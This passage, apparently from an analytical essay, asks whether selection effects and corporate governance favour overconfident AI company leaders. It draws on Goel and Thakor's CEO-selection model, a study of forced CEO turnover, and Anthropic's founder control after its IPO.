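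Selection might also affect who develops AI. People who believe that nobody can build advanced AI safely have good reason to leave an AI company or not to found one. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe this. If everyone who reached that conclusion stopped, only developers who thought the danger manageable would remain, whether or not they were right. The most active developers could then be too optimistic on average even if the wider field was not, as in the unilateralist's curse.

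The evidence is too thin to rule selection out. It covers two companies in detail and a third in outline, over about ten months. With only three companies, the ranking by growth would match the ranking by boldness one time in six by chance. The evidence on governments is mostly the conduct of one American administration. Voters can remove bold politicians, and The Korea Times suggests that public worries about AI helped candidates sceptical of data centres in the November midterm elections. That would be selection against boldness, though many other issues affect elections.

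### Do companies select confident leaders?

Competition for jobs inside companies might favour boldness even if competition between companies doesn't. *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models managers who compete to become chief executive. Each manager runs a project, and the managers with the best results are more likely to be promoted. Overconfident managers trust their own information too much (overprecision), so they underestimate their projects' risks and take more risk.

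Suppose ten equally able managers compete, and the best result wins. Their projects have the same average result, but one overconfident manager's results vary twice as much as the others'. If results follow a normal distribution, she has about a 24% chance of winning, while each of the others has about 8.5%. A lone gambler has the same advantage in any large winner-take-all contest.

A board may want to promote an overconfident executive even if it recognizes her overconfidence. In Goel and Thakor's model, a risk-averse chief executive with accurate beliefs turns down projects that would benefit shareholders, and moderate overconfidence corrects this. Too much overconfidence leads to bad investments, so the board dismisses chief executives who are extremely overconfident or extremely timid.

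Campbell, Gallmeyer and colleagues (2011) tested the prediction about dismissals in *CEO Optimism and Forced Turnover*. They measured chief executives' optimism partly by how the executives handled their own company's shares and options. Executives with unusually high or low optimism were more likely to lose their jobs than those in between. This supports the second part of the theory, but it doesn't show that overconfident managers win more promotions. The measure is indirect, since an executive may hold on to options because she likes risk or has good reason to expect success.

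In both the model and this test, boards try to serve shareholders. A level of confidence that is best for shareholders may be too high for everyone else when the worst losses are shared.

The promotion model also doesn't describe how Amodei and Altman reached their positions, because both helped found their companies. No board picked them from a group of managers based on rival projects. Investors and employees did choose to back them, which may also have favoured confidence, especially since confident people tend to seem more competent than they are.

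Dismissal is also a weaker check on founders. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's S-1 that its founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special share, and that together with employees they can overrule the trust meant to oversee it. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' control could protect caution by making such a promise easier to keep. But if they underestimate the danger, shareholders and the trust will also find it harder to replace them.
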